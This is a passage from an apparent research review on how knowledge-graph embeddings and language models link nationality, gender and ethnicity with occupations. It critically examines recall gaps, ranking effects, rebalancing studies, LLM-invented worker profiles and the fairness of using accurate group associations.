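A model can have a recall gap even if all its probabilities are correct. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people in group A are economists, and 50 of 1,000 in group B. In both groups, the only other evidence is a clue, such as a degree from a certain university, that appears in the records of 80% of economists and 10% of everyone else.

In group A, 160 economists and 80 other people have the clue, so a person with the clue has a 67% chance of being an economist. In group B, 40 economists and 95 others have it, so the chance is 30%. A classifier that chooses the likelier answer for each person will label all 240 people with the clue in group A as economists, and nobody in group B. Its recall is 80% in group A and zero in group B. The gap between the two groups' percentages of economists grows from 15 points in the data to 24 points in the predictions.

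The amplification comes from turning probabilities into yes-or-no answers. Averaging the probabilities instead would give 20% for group A and 5% for group B, matching the data. An operator who adds only the most likely occupation to a graph would still leave out every economist in group B, which is harmful even though the vectors have not amplified the skew. Studies can distinguish amplification in the vectors from amplification in the final choices by reporting average probabilities as well as those choices.

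### Nationality in Freebase and Wikidata

Keidar and colleagues provide the main published figures on recall by nationality. They used TransE, ComplEx, RotatE and DistMult, a simpler relative of ComplEx that uses only real numbers. For each nationality, they added up the gaps across all professions, then averaged the totals.

| | TransE | ComplEx | DistMult | RotatE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freebase nationality: predicted-rate gap | 0.280 | 0.361 | 0.289 | 0.277 |
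| Freebase nationality: recall gap | 0.267 | 0.296 | 0.215 | 0.368 |
| Wikidata citizenship: predicted-rate gap | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Wikidata citizenship: recall gap | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

The predicted-rate gap is nearly twice as large in Wikidata as in Freebase, but this may only reflect the number of professions. The Freebase classifier had 6 classes and the Wikidata classifier had 11. The average gap per class is 0.046 to 0.060 in Freebase and 0.047 to 0.050 in Wikidata.

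The recall gap differs in the opposite direction, and the number of classes makes this contrast larger. One possible reason is that the Freebase classifier was less accurate. It was right for 50% to 52% of people, while the Wikidata classifier, which was of a different type, was right for 63% to 70%. A classifier with little specific evidence about a person has to rely more on broad clues such as nationality, as in the example above.

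The recall gaps for Wikidata are also suspiciously low. With TransE, the classifier recognised 61% of true holders in the average class. If a country had 1,000 people in the test set, spread evenly over the 11 classes, chance alone would produce a total gap of about 0.45, even with the same true recall for every country. The total would be larger for smaller countries. The published average is 0.07. For the relation "sport", all four methods have a recall gap of 0.0, although exact ties in every profession are next to impossible. Perhaps the calculation returned zero whenever a profession had no recorded holders in a group. These figures are therefore weak evidence that the model recognises workers of all nationalities equally well.

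Keidar and colleagues suggest that patterns shared by all four methods of making the vectors come from the data or the classifier rather than from the method. This is reasonable for the predicted-rate gap, which was larger for nationality than for gender or language with every method on Freebase. But they did not calculate the same gap from people's recorded professions, so nobody can tell whether the predictions exaggerated or understated the differences in the data.

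Tests that compare people with the same true occupation also need a far larger sample than a simple count does. Schwertmann and colleagues compared men and women in a Wikidata sample, keeping occupations that appeared more than 100 times in the test set. Among people with a recorded gender, the test set had 72 male lawyers and 6 female ones, 31 male footballers and 1 female one, and 26 male screenwriters but no female ones, so recall for female screenwriters is undefined. Most nationalities would have even fewer people in each occupation.

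### Who comes top of the ranking

Bourli tested amplification by turning the prediction around. Instead of asking which job a person has, she asked which people were most likely to hold a given job, and took the K people with the highest scores. She then compared each group's share of this list with its share of the job's recorded holders:

gain = A's share of the top K − A's share of recorded holders

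The table gives her average gains in percentage points for the five most skewed jobs on each side, using a Freebase sample. A positive number means that British people, for example, took more of the top places in UK-leaning jobs than their share of the data would predict. TransH is a version of TransE that first projects the person and the job onto a plane specific to the relation.

| Jobs leaning towards | TransE: K = 5, 7, 10 | TransH: K = 5, 7, 10 |
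|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 12.0, 11.4, 0.0 | 44.0, 37.1, 28.0 |
| United States | 0.0, 2.9, 2.0 | 0.0, 2.9, 2.0 |
| German | −4.0, 2.84, −2.0 | 0.0, 5.7, 2.0 |
| African American | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 |

The 44-point gain is striking, but it involves few people. The five jobs have five places each, so each of the 25 places is worth 4 points. British people took 11 more places than expected with TransH and 3 more with TransE. The TransH surplus was 13 places at K = 7 and 14 at K = 10, so most of it was already in the first five places for each job.

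Americans could have gained at most 14 points, because they already make up 86% of the American and British people in this sample and an even higher share in jobs that lean American. British people could have gained much more. The zeros for African American jobs are similar, since Bourli notes that the expected share was already 100% for some of them. A zero in this table therefore does not show that training was neutral toward a group.

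The two models learned from the same facts, so the difference between 12 and 44 points cannot come from the data alone. It could come from the method, or partly from the random starting values, which can change a model's top predictions even when its accuracy stays the same.

### How a ranking enlarges a small difference

A small difference in the vectors can produce a large gain in a ranking. If five British engineers each score 0.91 and five American engineers each score 0.90, the scores differ by about 1%, but the British share rises from 50% of all ten engineers to 100% of the top five.

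The effect is strongest at the top. Suppose 100 British and 100 American engineers have scores that follow a bell curve, and the British average is half a standard deviation higher. British engineers will then make up about 60% of the top 100 and 77% of the top five. Bourli's results for gender in Wikidata fit this pattern. With TransE, women's gain in female-leaning jobs fell from 16 points at K = 10 to 7 at K = 20 and 0.4 at K = 100.

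Her test is a poor measure of how much training changed the vectors, but it can still be useful for studying what users see, because someone who sees only the first five names is affected by the ranking, not the scores. In *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier*, Mattos, Lina and Silva (2025) use the same fact to argue against demographic parity, since two groups can have similar scores while one fills the top places. *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity* (2026), a reproduction of their work, also found that demographic parity can hide such gaps.

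Mattos and colleagues studied links between people, such as suggested contacts, but their alternative measure would also work for occupations. At every cut-off k, it compares the mix of groups in the top k with the mix in the graph, using a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. It then averages the results with weights of 1 ÷ log₂(k + 1), so the first places count most. If two groups are equally common in the graph, the order A, A, B, B scores 0.45 and the order A, B, B, A scores 0.28. No order of these four people scores zero, because the first place can only go to one group. Unlike Bourli's test, this measure does not require choosing a single K.

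### Graphs with a known skew

Bourli also ran her test on ten artificial graphs, each with 100,000 people and 200 occupations. She labeled each occupation male or female, then gave each position in it to someone of that gender with probability 0.8. Five graphs had equal numbers of men and women, and five had 70% men. The graphs recorded only each person's gender and occupation, so differences in birthplace or period could not affect the results.

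In the graphs with equal numbers, TransE tended to rank extra men at the top for the most male-skewed jobs and extra women at the top for the most female-skewed jobs. The effect weakened as K rose from 10 to 500. TransH did not amplify the skew in these graphs, so training on skewed data does not always amplify the skew.

In the graphs with 70% men, men also gained places in many female jobs. A group's size can therefore affect predictions separately from the jobs its members do. This effect does not explain the British gains in Freebase, where British people were the smaller group.

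Ranking can again account for part of the result. If a man's occupation is missing from the graph, his gender is the only fact left about him. For a job whose holders are 80% men, a model that has learned the pattern perfectly should rank all such men above all such women, which would fill the top K with men. Bourli could have measured this effect better with graphs that had no skew, or several levels of it, but all ten used 0.8. For nationality, researchers could build graphs with one large country and several small ones, give some of the countries identical job rates, and see which differences still appear.

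### Changing the data to test the model

Radstok and colleagues argue that the data, not the models, cause bias. To test this, they trained TransE and DistMult on small samples of Wikidata and DBpedia, then added women until the most common occupations had more equal numbers of men and women. They reasoned that a bias only in the original graph would come from the data, while a bias in both versions would come from the model or some pattern they had not measured. For each occupation, they compared women's share of recorded holders with their share of the top 100 predictions. The table shows the Wikidata results.

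| Occupation | Original data | TransE | Rebalanced data | TransE | DistMult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician | 13.4% | 20.0% | 33.9% | 47.0% | 49.0% |
| Writer | 24.8% | 25.3% | 34.7% | 74.7% | 61.0% |
| Actor | 57.1% | 61.6% | 56.7% | 66.7% | 63.0% |
| Football player | 0.9% | 2.0% | 49.5% | 91.9% | 50.0% |
| Physicist | 1.8% | 2.0% | 26.5% | 44.0% | 58.0% |

In the original graph, TransE's predictions stayed within 7 points of the data and slightly favoured women in every occupation. Adding women to the graph raised their share of the predictions, so the data clearly affect the results. But the predictions also moved much further from the data, by as much as 42 points for football players. This suggests, by the researchers' own reasoning, that the model or an unmeasured pattern caused the larger gap.

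Radstok and colleagues suggest that having more people in the graph made the predictions more variable. Ordinary sampling variation is too small to explain the football result. In a random sample of 100 people from a group that was 49.5% female, the share of women would typically differ from that figure by about 5 percentage points. The choice of model also mattered, since TransE gave 91.9% women and DistMult gave 50.0% with the same rebalanced data.

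How the researchers chose the new women may also have contributed. They preferred women whose records used many of the graph's existing relations and whose values, such as places or teams, were already in the graph. So even with equal numbers of men and women, these women may have been easier to link to an occupation than the men, although they had slightly fewer facts on average.

Balancing a dataset by nationality could change how complete its records are. An editor who added Indian engineers to match the number of British ones might add people with much fuller or much thinner records. A change in the predictions could then come from the completeness of the records rather than the number of engineers.

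### Tracing a score to single facts

Counting people does not show which facts produced a score. In a study limited to gender, Du and colleagues used influence functions, the approximation behind their flip effect, to estimate how an occupation's error gap would change if one triple were missing from the training data.

Triples that linked people to professions had the most influence. For "singer", they made up 74% of the top 1% of triples whose removal would push the gap towards men, and 78% of the top 1% whose removal would push it towards women. Most of the triples in the first set were about women, which makes sense because removing a triple about a female singer leaves the remaining data more male. As with the flip effect, triples about people with many recorded facts had little influence.

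In the retraining check described earlier, deleting the most influential triples changed the gaps for mathematician, singer and artist considerably, but deleting the same number of random triples hardly changed them. The estimates therefore identify facts that the score depends on.

For "economist" in Wikidata, the method could show whether the link with Jewish people depends mainly on the occupation triples of the 27 recorded economists or on other facts about them, such as where they studied. But it would miss some indirect effects, because the approximation gives zero influence to any triple that contains neither the occupation nor one of its holders. For example, the fact that London is in the United Kingdom would get zero influence, even if it helped connect London-born barristers with British citizenship.

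Tracing also cannot show how much of a score comes from the data and how much from training. It holds the training method fixed and attributes changes in the score to triples, so it can identify the facts TransE relied on but cannot show whether DistMult would have used them the same way.

### Hiding occupations in 21 countries

A model trained on someone's occupation may have memorized it. *Social Biases in Knowledge Representations of Wikidata* avoids this by hiding half of the people in each occupation during training, as described earlier. The researchers built a separate graph for each of 21 countries and regions and tested four ways of making vectors. Two of these are new to this report: CompGCN, a graph neural network, and GeKC, which can also generate new triples.

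The table gives the average recall and false-alarm rates for men and women. A false alarm means the classifier assigned an occupation to someone who does not have it in the graph.

| Method | Recall: men, women | False alarms: men, women |
|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.90, 0.86 | 0.15, 0.16 |
| DistMult | 0.84, 0.83 | 0.17, 0.20 |
| CompGCN | 0.85, 0.85 | 0.13, 0.13 |
| GeKC | 0.90, 0.81 | 0.07, 0.07 |

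The recall gap ranges from zero with CompGCN to nine points with GeKC, so the choice of method probably affects how evenly a classifier recognises workers. These averages can hide gaps in individual jobs, because a gap favouring men in one job can cancel out a gap favouring women in another.

The study labels "economist" as male-biased in France, Germany and Spain. This usually means that the classifier recognised a larger share of male economists than of female ones, not that it treated economists as more common among men. As the clue example showed, unequal numbers of male and female economists could produce such a gap without any distortion in the vectors.

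The researchers then grouped countries by how many of their occupations fell into each category of bias, and found a split that roughly matched the Global North and the Global South. They link this split to differences in economic development and gender equality. But they didn't divide the counts by each country's total number of occupations, and Wikidata records many more occupations for some countries than for others, so the split may partly reflect how well Wikidata covers each country. New Zealand, a rich country with a small population, fell into the mostly southern group with both CompGCN and GeKC, while Brazil fell into the northern group with CompGCN.

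The study tests only gender and age within each country, so it never compares a French economist with an Indian one in the same model. The researchers leave ethnicity for future work. To test nationality, researchers could train one model on all the countries, hide some economists from each, and compare how many the model recognised. They would also need to compare people with similar numbers of recorded facts. Otherwise, a model could recognise French economists more often because Wikidata contains more information about them.

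## The same question in language models

A language model learns from text rather than triples, so it has no relation called "occupation" and no fixed vector for Mira Tolan. It can still link groups with jobs. Researchers study these links by counting what a model writes or by examining the vectors inside it.

### How a language model represents a person

The model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a learned starting vector. A series of layers then updates each vector using the tokens before it, and the updated vectors are called activations. In a sentence that begins "Mira Tolan, a Canadian economist,", the activation at the second comma can contain information about her name, nationality and job. That activation would be different if the sentence called her a nurse from Beirut, so the model builds a new representation of her for every text.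 For a well-known person, this representation can also include facts learned in training that the text doesn't mention.

A probe is a simple classifier that tries to recover a fact, such as a person's nationality, from the activations. If it succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not use it. To find out, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes. A common method takes the average activation for texts about group A, subtracts the average for group B, and adds a multiple of the difference to an activation h in a new text:

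steered activation = h + α × (average for A − average for B)

This method, called steering, resembles Fisher and colleagues' nudge, but its effect is less predictable because the changed activation then passes through later layers, which are nonlinear. The same change can have a large effect in one text and almost none in another.

### What a name carries besides nationality

Real requests to a model often include a person's name but not their ethnicity, so many studies use names to represent groups. But names also hint at age, class and religion. And if most texts containing a rare name are about one famous footballer, a model may link the name to football, whatever group the researchers chose it to represent.

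Names are especially poor evidence of nationality because they reflect language and ancestry more than citizenship. Someone called Maria Garcia could be Spanish, Mexican, Filipino or American. Forcada Rodríguez, Perez-de-Viñaspre and colleagues (2025), in *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses*, criticise the use of names to indicate nationality and state the country in their prompts instead.

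An experiment on American ethnic groups shows how far a name can miss its target. Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, asked four models to describe people, whom they identified by a label such as "a Hispanic man" or by a name such as Juan. They took the ethnic names from an analysis of New York City baby names, which gave each name a neutrality score:

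neutrality = 1 − the sum of the squared shares of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian babies with that name

If 90% of the babies with a name were White and 10% Hispanic, the score would be 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18. Wang and colleagues chose the names with the lowest scores for each group.

With the "White" names, between 72% and 82% of each model's profiles were Jewish. "Rabbi" made up 24% of the occupations from Llama 3.1 70B and 16% of those from Command R+. When the prompt used the label "White" instead, GPT-4o mini described every person as Christian. The likely explanation is that the names used almost only by White New Yorkers include many from the city's Orthodox Jewish communities. The score selects a group's most distinctive names, which need not be typical of the group. The sample was also small, with ten names per ethnic group and five profiles per name, so one unusual name could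 affect a tenth of a group's results.

Labels and names also led to different jobs. GPT-4o mini assigned the job of software engineer to 92% of the people labelled Asian, but to only 6% of the people with Asian names. A test that uses only names could therefore miss a strong association with the group itself.

Names can affect a language model's answers even when they should be irrelevant. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference Over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models logic questions such as whether someone who is "probably" going to a party "might" be there. They varied the names among seven origins, including Indian, Russian and French, and found that answers depended on the origin. So when a study attributes such differences to beliefs about jobs, some of the effect may instead come from how the model processes unfamiliar names.

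### Invented workers and American labour statistics

The most detailed comparison with official figures covers race, and only in the United States. For *Generating the Modal Worker*, Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked four models to invent American workers in 41 occupations, giving each a name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary and short biography. They requested 10,000 profiles per occupation from GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 and Mistral-medium, and 1,000 from DeepSeek V3.1. Each profile was requested separately so that a model could not balance one against another. They report more than 1.5 million profiles, although these numbers give a total of about 1.27 million. Providers have since retired some of the models, so the results describe an earlier generation.

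The comparison figures came from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics for 2023. Averaged over occupations and models, White workers were underrepresented by 31 percentage points and Black workers by 9, while Hispanic workers were overrepresented by 17 points and Asian workers by 12.

Part of the White shortfall comes from how the two sources count people. The Bureau also counts Hispanic workers under a race, usually White, so its shares add up to more than 100%. The models gave more than one label to fewer than 1% of their workers. If both sources used exclusive categories, the four differences would add up to about zero. They add up to −11, so double counting could explain up to about 11 of the 31 points. The effect is much larger for cooks, where the official shares overlap by about 33 points.

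Van der Linden and colleagues also fitted a curve to each model's results across occupations. The first number in each table cell is the shift, in percentage points, for an occupation where the group's real share is at its median. The second is the slope relative to an accurate model. A positive value means the model exaggerated differences between occupations, and −1 means its share did not rise with the real share. The published coefficients imply the median real shares.

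| Group | Median real share | GPT-4 | Gemini 2.5 | Mistral-medium | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 79% | −23.7, +1.52 | −44.3, −0.06 | −34.6, +0.36 | −17.7, +1.24 |
| Hispanic | 18% | +4.7, +0.91 | +6.8, +0.56 | +12.5, −0.47 | −0.5, +2.16 |
| Black | 11% | −10.9, −0.85 | −10.8, −0.90 | −11.1, −1.00 | −10.6, −1.00 |
| Asian | 4% | −2.8, +2.03 | +12.6, +1.05 | −4.1, +2.67 | −3.7, +2.80 |

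The result for Black workers is the most consistent. In an occupation where 11% of workers are Black, all four models produced almost none. GPT-4 still produced Black workers in a few jobs, such as security guard and bus driver. The slopes are negative because the models left Black workers out of most occupations, not because they stereotyped less.

Three of the four models produced too few Asian workers in the typical occupation, yet the average Asian share over all occupations was 12 percentage points too high. A few extreme jobs account for much of that excess. Mistral-medium overstated the Asian share of biologists by 87 points, and DeepSeek overstated the Asian share of librarians by 82.

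The reported significance tests are a poor guide to which slopes matter because they compare each coefficient with 1. The formula predicts the log-odds of a group's share from the real share itself, so an accurate model would have a coefficient of at least 4. Gemini's slope for White workers is almost exactly accurate, yet its test result is highly significant.

### How varied the invented workers were

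A model can give the right overall mix of people and still describe nearly everyone in a particular job the same way. To measure variety within a job, van der Linden and colleagues used entropy:

entropy = −sum of (p × log₂ p) over the groups

Here p is a group's share of the workers. The result is 0 if everyone belongs to one group and 2 if four groups have equal shares. Real occupations averaged about 1.3, while those generated by GPT-4, Mistral-medium and DeepSeek averaged between 0.62 and 0.83. In DeepSeek's median occupation, 97% of the invented workers belonged to a single group.

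This is similar to the amplification that occurs when a classifier always picks the likeliest answer. But always picking the real majority would not have produced Mistral-medium's Asian biologists, so the model must also have ranked the wrong group as most likely.

Gemini's average entropy was 1.26, close to the real figure, but it spread workers across groups in the wrong proportions and had the largest White shortfall of the four models. Despite the realistic average, it gave some jobs little variety, making 99.9% of housekeepers and 96.0% of cooks Hispanic.

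All these results come from one prompt, and earlier research found that small changes in wording can alter the mix of people a model describes. The four models' similarities suggest shared influences, such as similar training text, but the shared prompt could also have contributed.

### Treating groups alike and matching the population

Wang and colleagues separated two problems that a single bias score would mix together. Their stereotype score measures how much a model's descriptions differ between groups. For each of gender, ethnicity and age, they found the two groups whose profiles differed most, using a standard distance between distributions, then averaged the three distances. Their deviation score is the share of statistical tests in which the profiles differed significantly from American survey figures for the same group.

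A model can have a low stereotype score and a high deviation score. When GPT-4o mini received only names, it described almost everyone as politically liberal. Its stereotype score for politics was close to zero (0.007) because it treated the groups alike, but its deviation score was 0.889 because it was wrong about nearly all of them.

The deviation score counts significant results without measuring how large the errors are, so it also depends on sample size. Most groups had 50 profiles. If 1% of a group is Hindu, an accurate model would produce no Hindus in 61% of samples that size, so the test could not detect a model that never mentions them. This helps explain why GPT-4o mini's deviation score for religion was only 0.292 with labels, although it made 98% of Asian profiles Buddhist and every Black profile Christian.

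The survey figures covered politics, religion, sexual orientation and social class, but not occupation. Wang and colleagues considered real occupational distributions too hard to obtain. For race in the United States, however, they could have used the Bureau's figures for comparison, which give each group's share of the workers in an occupation. Bayes' rule can convert this into the share of each group that works in that occupation.

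Some of the occupation results are so extreme that judging them doesn't require a precise baseline. GPT-4o mini assigned the occupation of community organizer to 64% of people labelled Black and 48% of people labelled Hispanic, and software engineer to 92% of people labelled Asian. Software engineering is more common among Asian Americans than among other Americans, but most Asian Americans do something else, so the model's output exaggerates a real difference.

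### Do models exaggerate real differences?

The software engineers fit the kernel-of-truth model, in which a stereotype exaggerates a real difference. Jeoung and colleagues tested this idea on U.S. Republicans and Democrats. In a national survey, supporters of each party had placed themselves on scales for ten political issues. On health insurance, for example, 1 meant a government plan and 7 meant private insurance. The researchers asked six models to place each party on the same scales and compared the answers with the supporters' positions.

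They measured exaggeration with a number γ:

predicted position of A = A's true average + γ × (A's true average − B's true average)

The prediction is accurate if γ is 0 and overshoots by the whole distance between the groups if γ is 1. The table shows the average γ over the survey questions and the resulting prediction for Republicans if the true averages were 4.5 for Republicans and 3.5 for Democrats.

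| Who made the prediction | Average γ | Predicted Republican position |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.44 | 4.94 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.59 | 5.09 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.76 | 5.26 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.86 | 5.36 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 5.39 |
| GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro | 1.66 | 6.16 |

On average, every model exaggerated more than people did, but γ varied a lot between questions, partly because the formula divides the error by the gap between the parties. A small error therefore produces a large γ when the parties are close. With only ten questions, the difference from people is fairly clear for GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro and uncertain for the others. On a separate questionnaire about moral values, γ ranged from −0.33 to 0.90, with no human predictions for comparison.

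Survey respondents gave their own positions, but the models had to place "the Democratic Party" or "the Republican Party". A party's leaders and official policies may be more extreme than its average supporter. If so, part of γ would reflect a correct answer to a different question. People also placed the parties, so their predictions are a fairer standard than the supporters' positions.

These results do not show that models exaggerate occupational differences by a similar amount. Occupations have no natural order, so a group has no average occupation to put into the formula. Researchers could instead ask a model what percentage of each group holds each job, then estimate θ, the exaggeration parameter in Bordalo and colleagues' formula for believed shares. Jeoung and colleagues did not do this. The audit of invented workers gives mixed support for exaggeration, since the slopes were positive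 for Asian workers and negative for Black workers. People's beliefs about occupations need not follow the political pattern either, since the review of gender stereotypes found that people tended to underestimate gender differences in who does which job.

Models can also produce stereotypes that don't reflect any real difference between groups. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026) showed people abstract art and inkblots and asked what they saw. They then asked other people and two models to predict what members of certain groups, such as Republicans or city dwellers, would see. If the groups really saw different things, a classifier should be able to identify a person's group from their answers. On people's own answers, it was right only 46% to 60% of the time, where 50% is chance.

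The classifiers could more easily tell the groups apart from people's predictions about them (57% to 79% accuracy) and from GPT-4o mini's predictions (71% to nearly 100%). Zhao and colleagues call this "stereotype hallucination" because the differences the model predicted were not exaggerations of differences in the real answers. Training the models further on people's responses did not eliminate it. The classifiers were the same two language models, so they may have recognised stereotypes that they shared. The study covered neither ethnicity nor occupation, but it shows that an association in a model's output is not evidence of even a small real difference.

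### Job advice for people from different countries

Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues studied nationality and occupation directly, which few others have done. Their prompts asked for job suggestions for a friend who had lost their job and might have to return to a named country. The prompts covered 25 countries of origin, four sets of pronouns and three languages (English, Spanish and German), and placed the friend in the United States, Britain, Spain, Mexico or Germany. Five models from the Llama family received 300,000 prompts in total. Another model sorted the suggested jobs into 22 broad categories, and its choices matched those of human sorters for 87.6% of a sample.

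Several models gave job advice that varied by nationality. Llama 2 often suggested food service jobs for people from Japan and Mexico. Service work was also suggested disproportionately for people from the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Colombia. Country and gender also interacted. For Canadians, Latxa, a version of Llama 2 with further training in Basque, tended to suggest project management for men and caregiving or cleaning for women.

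The researchers compared these results with a uniform distribution, in which each country has an equal share of every job category. This is a reasonable test of whether a model gives everyone similar advice, since the prompts did not mention the friend's qualifications. It cannot show whether the associations match the jobs migrants do. Comparing the results with the OECD's figures on immigrants' occupations by country of birth could show this for many of these countries.

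Llama 3 Instruct, which had extra training to follow instructions, gave job suggestions that varied much less between countries than those of the basic Llama 3. Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues concluded that this training reduces bias. But the basic model often suggested no job. In English, it produced 7,837 suggestions, compared with 281,124 from Llama 3 Instruct. Across 25 countries and 22 categories, that averages about 14 suggestions per combination for the basic model and 511 for Llama 3 Instruct. Even if both models chose jobs without regard to country, random variation would typically be about 27% of the expected count for the basic model and 4% for Llama 3 Instruct. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from the larger number of suggestions.

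This research still lacks official figures from outside the United States. Both Van der Linden et al. and Wang et al. suggest using them in future work. Their findings are about race, so they cannot show how a model links French, Indian or Kenyan people with jobs, or whether those links match each country's workforce.

### What a model's answers can hide

Even a model whose answers match official figures may contain associations that affect other tasks. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for such associations in three small, older models: Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. To get an expertise vector, they averaged the activations for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted the average for sentences written by a supposed beginner. They then computed an expertise score for each new prompt by projecting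 the activation at its end onto this vector, much as Bourli projected occupations onto a group difference. To check that the vector affected the models' answers, they steered with it. Adding it made the answers harder to read, and subtracting it made them easier. For nearly all 20 professions they tested, the score was also higher when the prompt stated a relevant profession than when it stated an unrelated one.

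Fuentes and Mueller then added a group label, such as "I'm a woman" or "I'm Hispanic", to 2,000 questions about work. Gemma 2 2B gave higher expertise scores to White and Black users than to Hispanic and Asian users. Gemma 2 9B gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users. The reading level of the answers changed little with race or gender but differed between high-income and low-income users. The researchers concluded that tests of a model's answers can miss bias in its representations.

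The evidence for race and gender is weaker than this conclusion suggests. A caption to the main results reports no significant differences between these groups, which is hard to reconcile with the text. An appendix reports a small but consistent difference in reading level in favour of Asian users. Reading level is also a narrow measure of an answer, since two users could receive equally complex advice about different careers.

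A second experiment used 111 résumés for an IT job, with names chosen to suggest Black or White men or women. Steering again changed hiring rates. Subtracting the expertise vector reduced Llama 3 8B's from 95.3% to 41.2%, and adding it raised Gemma 2 2B's from 49.6% to 74.6%. Without steering, neither hiring rates nor expertise scores differed significantly between the groups. The experiment therefore shows that the vector can influence hiring, but it does not show a hidden difference between the groups. Fuentes and Mueller's steering steps may also have been much larger than the natural variation between people, so a strong effect from steering does not mean that small differences in the scores would change a decision.

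Their broader point does not depend on these results. Suppose a model recommends any candidate whose internal score is above 0.5, and equally qualified candidates from groups A and B score 0.9 and 0.6. The model recommends all of them, so a test of its answers shows no disparity. If an employer asks for only the strongest candidates and the cut-off rises to 0.8, the model will recommend only those from group A.

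Matching official statistics has the same limitation. A developer could instruct a model to use the Bureau's percentages whenever it invents American workers. Its invented librarians would then have the right mix of groups, but this would not change the associations the model uses when it gives career advice or assesses a résumé. An audit covers only the tasks and prompts that the researchers chose.

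A difference inside the model might match the real workforce, so it doesn't prove a stereotype either. Researchers could test the effect of nationality by varying a person's stated citizenship, keeping their qualifications the same, and measuring both the activations and the answers across several tasks. They would still need official figures to tell whether any association between nationality and occupation was accurate. Keeping qualifications fixed would help them tell whether the model applied that association even when the person's qualifications were enough to answer the question.

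## When an accurate association should still not be used

Suppose that a model's associations between nationalities and occupations match official figures exactly, leaving no residual. A developer could then defend using them in three steps:

1. The association matches real proportions.
2. True information improves predictions.
3. Using the association is therefore acceptable.

How well each step holds depends on what the model is used for, such as filling in a missing occupation in a knowledge graph, checking a claim about a named person, or ranking job applicants.

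### Whose proportions?

An association can match the workforce and still be wrong for the people a model is applied to. A model that fills gaps in Wikidata should reflect the occupations of people in Wikidata, a fifth of whom are researchers. In the earlier engineering example, engineers were twice as common in country A's workforce as in country B's, but half as common in the graph. A model that used the workforce association to fill gaps in the graph would wrongly predict that people from country A are more likely to be engineers than people from country B.

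The relevant population for checking a claim is the people someone has made that claim about. If contributors are usually right, most people they submit as economists are economists, even if economists are rare in both groups.

Job applicants have already trained for the work and chosen to apply. The share of a nationality working as engineers reflects how many people enter the profession, so it doesn't measure how qualified the applicants are. If one group finds it harder to enter, its applicants could even be better qualified on average.

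### What the group adds to a prediction

The second step is often true on average, but the average can hide how errors are distributed between groups. In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 people in group A and 50 of 1,000 in group B were economists, and a clue in people's records helped to identify them. The table compares a classifier that uses only the clue with one that also uses the group.

| | Ignores the group | Uses the group |
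|---|---|---|
| People classified correctly | 1,775 of 2,000 (88.8%) | 1,830 of 2,000 (91.5%) |
| Economists found in group A | 160 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Economists found in group B | 40 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| People in group B wrongly labelled economists | 95 | 0 |

Using the group raises accuracy by avoiding 95 false entries, but it misses all 40 economists that the other classifier found in group B. An operator who considers a missed economist more than about 2.4 times as bad as a false entry should ignore the group.

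When checking a claim, the group matters less as direct evidence improves. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × strength of the evidence

In the first invented workforce, 0.6% of group A and 0.2% of group B were economists. Suppose a source is 1,000 times as likely to call someone an economist if they are one than if they aren't. The claim then has an 86% chance of being true for a member of group A and a 67% chance for a member of group B. A system that requires 80% would accept the claim for group A and reject it for group B on identical evidence. If the source were 100,000 times as likely to call an economist one, the chances would be 99.8% and 99.5%, and the system would accept both claims.

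A checker can often consult a biography or an employer's website, so the group's base rate has the most influence when the checker has looked at little else. The base rate is therefore a poor reason to reject a claim, although it could reasonably prompt a search for better evidence.

### Ranking applicants by group averages

In a standard economic model of statistical discrimination, an employer combines an applicant's test score with the true average of the applicant's group:

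estimated ability = r × applicant's score + (1 − r) × group average

Suppose the test's reliability, r, is 0.6, and the average scores are 60 for group A and 50 for group B. Two applicants who both score 80 receive estimates of 72 and 68, so the applicant from group A ranks higher.

If the averages are correct, these estimates have smaller errors on average than the raw scores, which is the best argument for using them. But the second applicant loses the job because of other people's scores. Better evidence about individuals reduces this conflict. With a reliability of 0.9, the estimates would be 78 and 77. An association between a nationality and engineering doesn't even supply the average this formula needs, because it measures who does the job rather than how well they do it.

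The third step also conflicts with the law in many cases. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that US federal law generally prohibits discrimination based on protected attributes such as race, ethnicity and sex. The exceptions they list include qualifications a business genuinely needs, national security, and remedies for past discrimination, but not statistical accuracy.

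Even an accurate association should not be used if doing so would prolong the effects of past exclusion. In the earlier example of a country that once barred group B from practising law, dividing people by age corrected the model's mistake about young lawyers. But suppose the ban still has an effect because few young people in group B have relatives who can help them enter the profession. A lower rate of lawyers would then be accurate for young people in group B too. If law firms used that rate to rank applicants, they would prolong the effects of the ban.

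### When predictions become evidence

Predictions can also change the data that later models learn from. Suppose a graph starts with the 2,000 people in the clue example, all with correct occupations. An operator then adds 1,000 more people from each group, with the same true mix of jobs but no recorded occupations, and fills in their occupations with the classifier that uses the group.

The classifier labels 240 of the new people in group A as economists, 80 of them wrongly, and nobody in group B. The graph now has 440 economists among 2,000 people in group A and 50 among 2,000 in group B. The rate ratio rises from 4 to 8.8, and a second round raises it to 13.6, although the true ratio is still 4. If researchers tested the next model against the completed graph, they would count the previous model's mistakes as correct answers.

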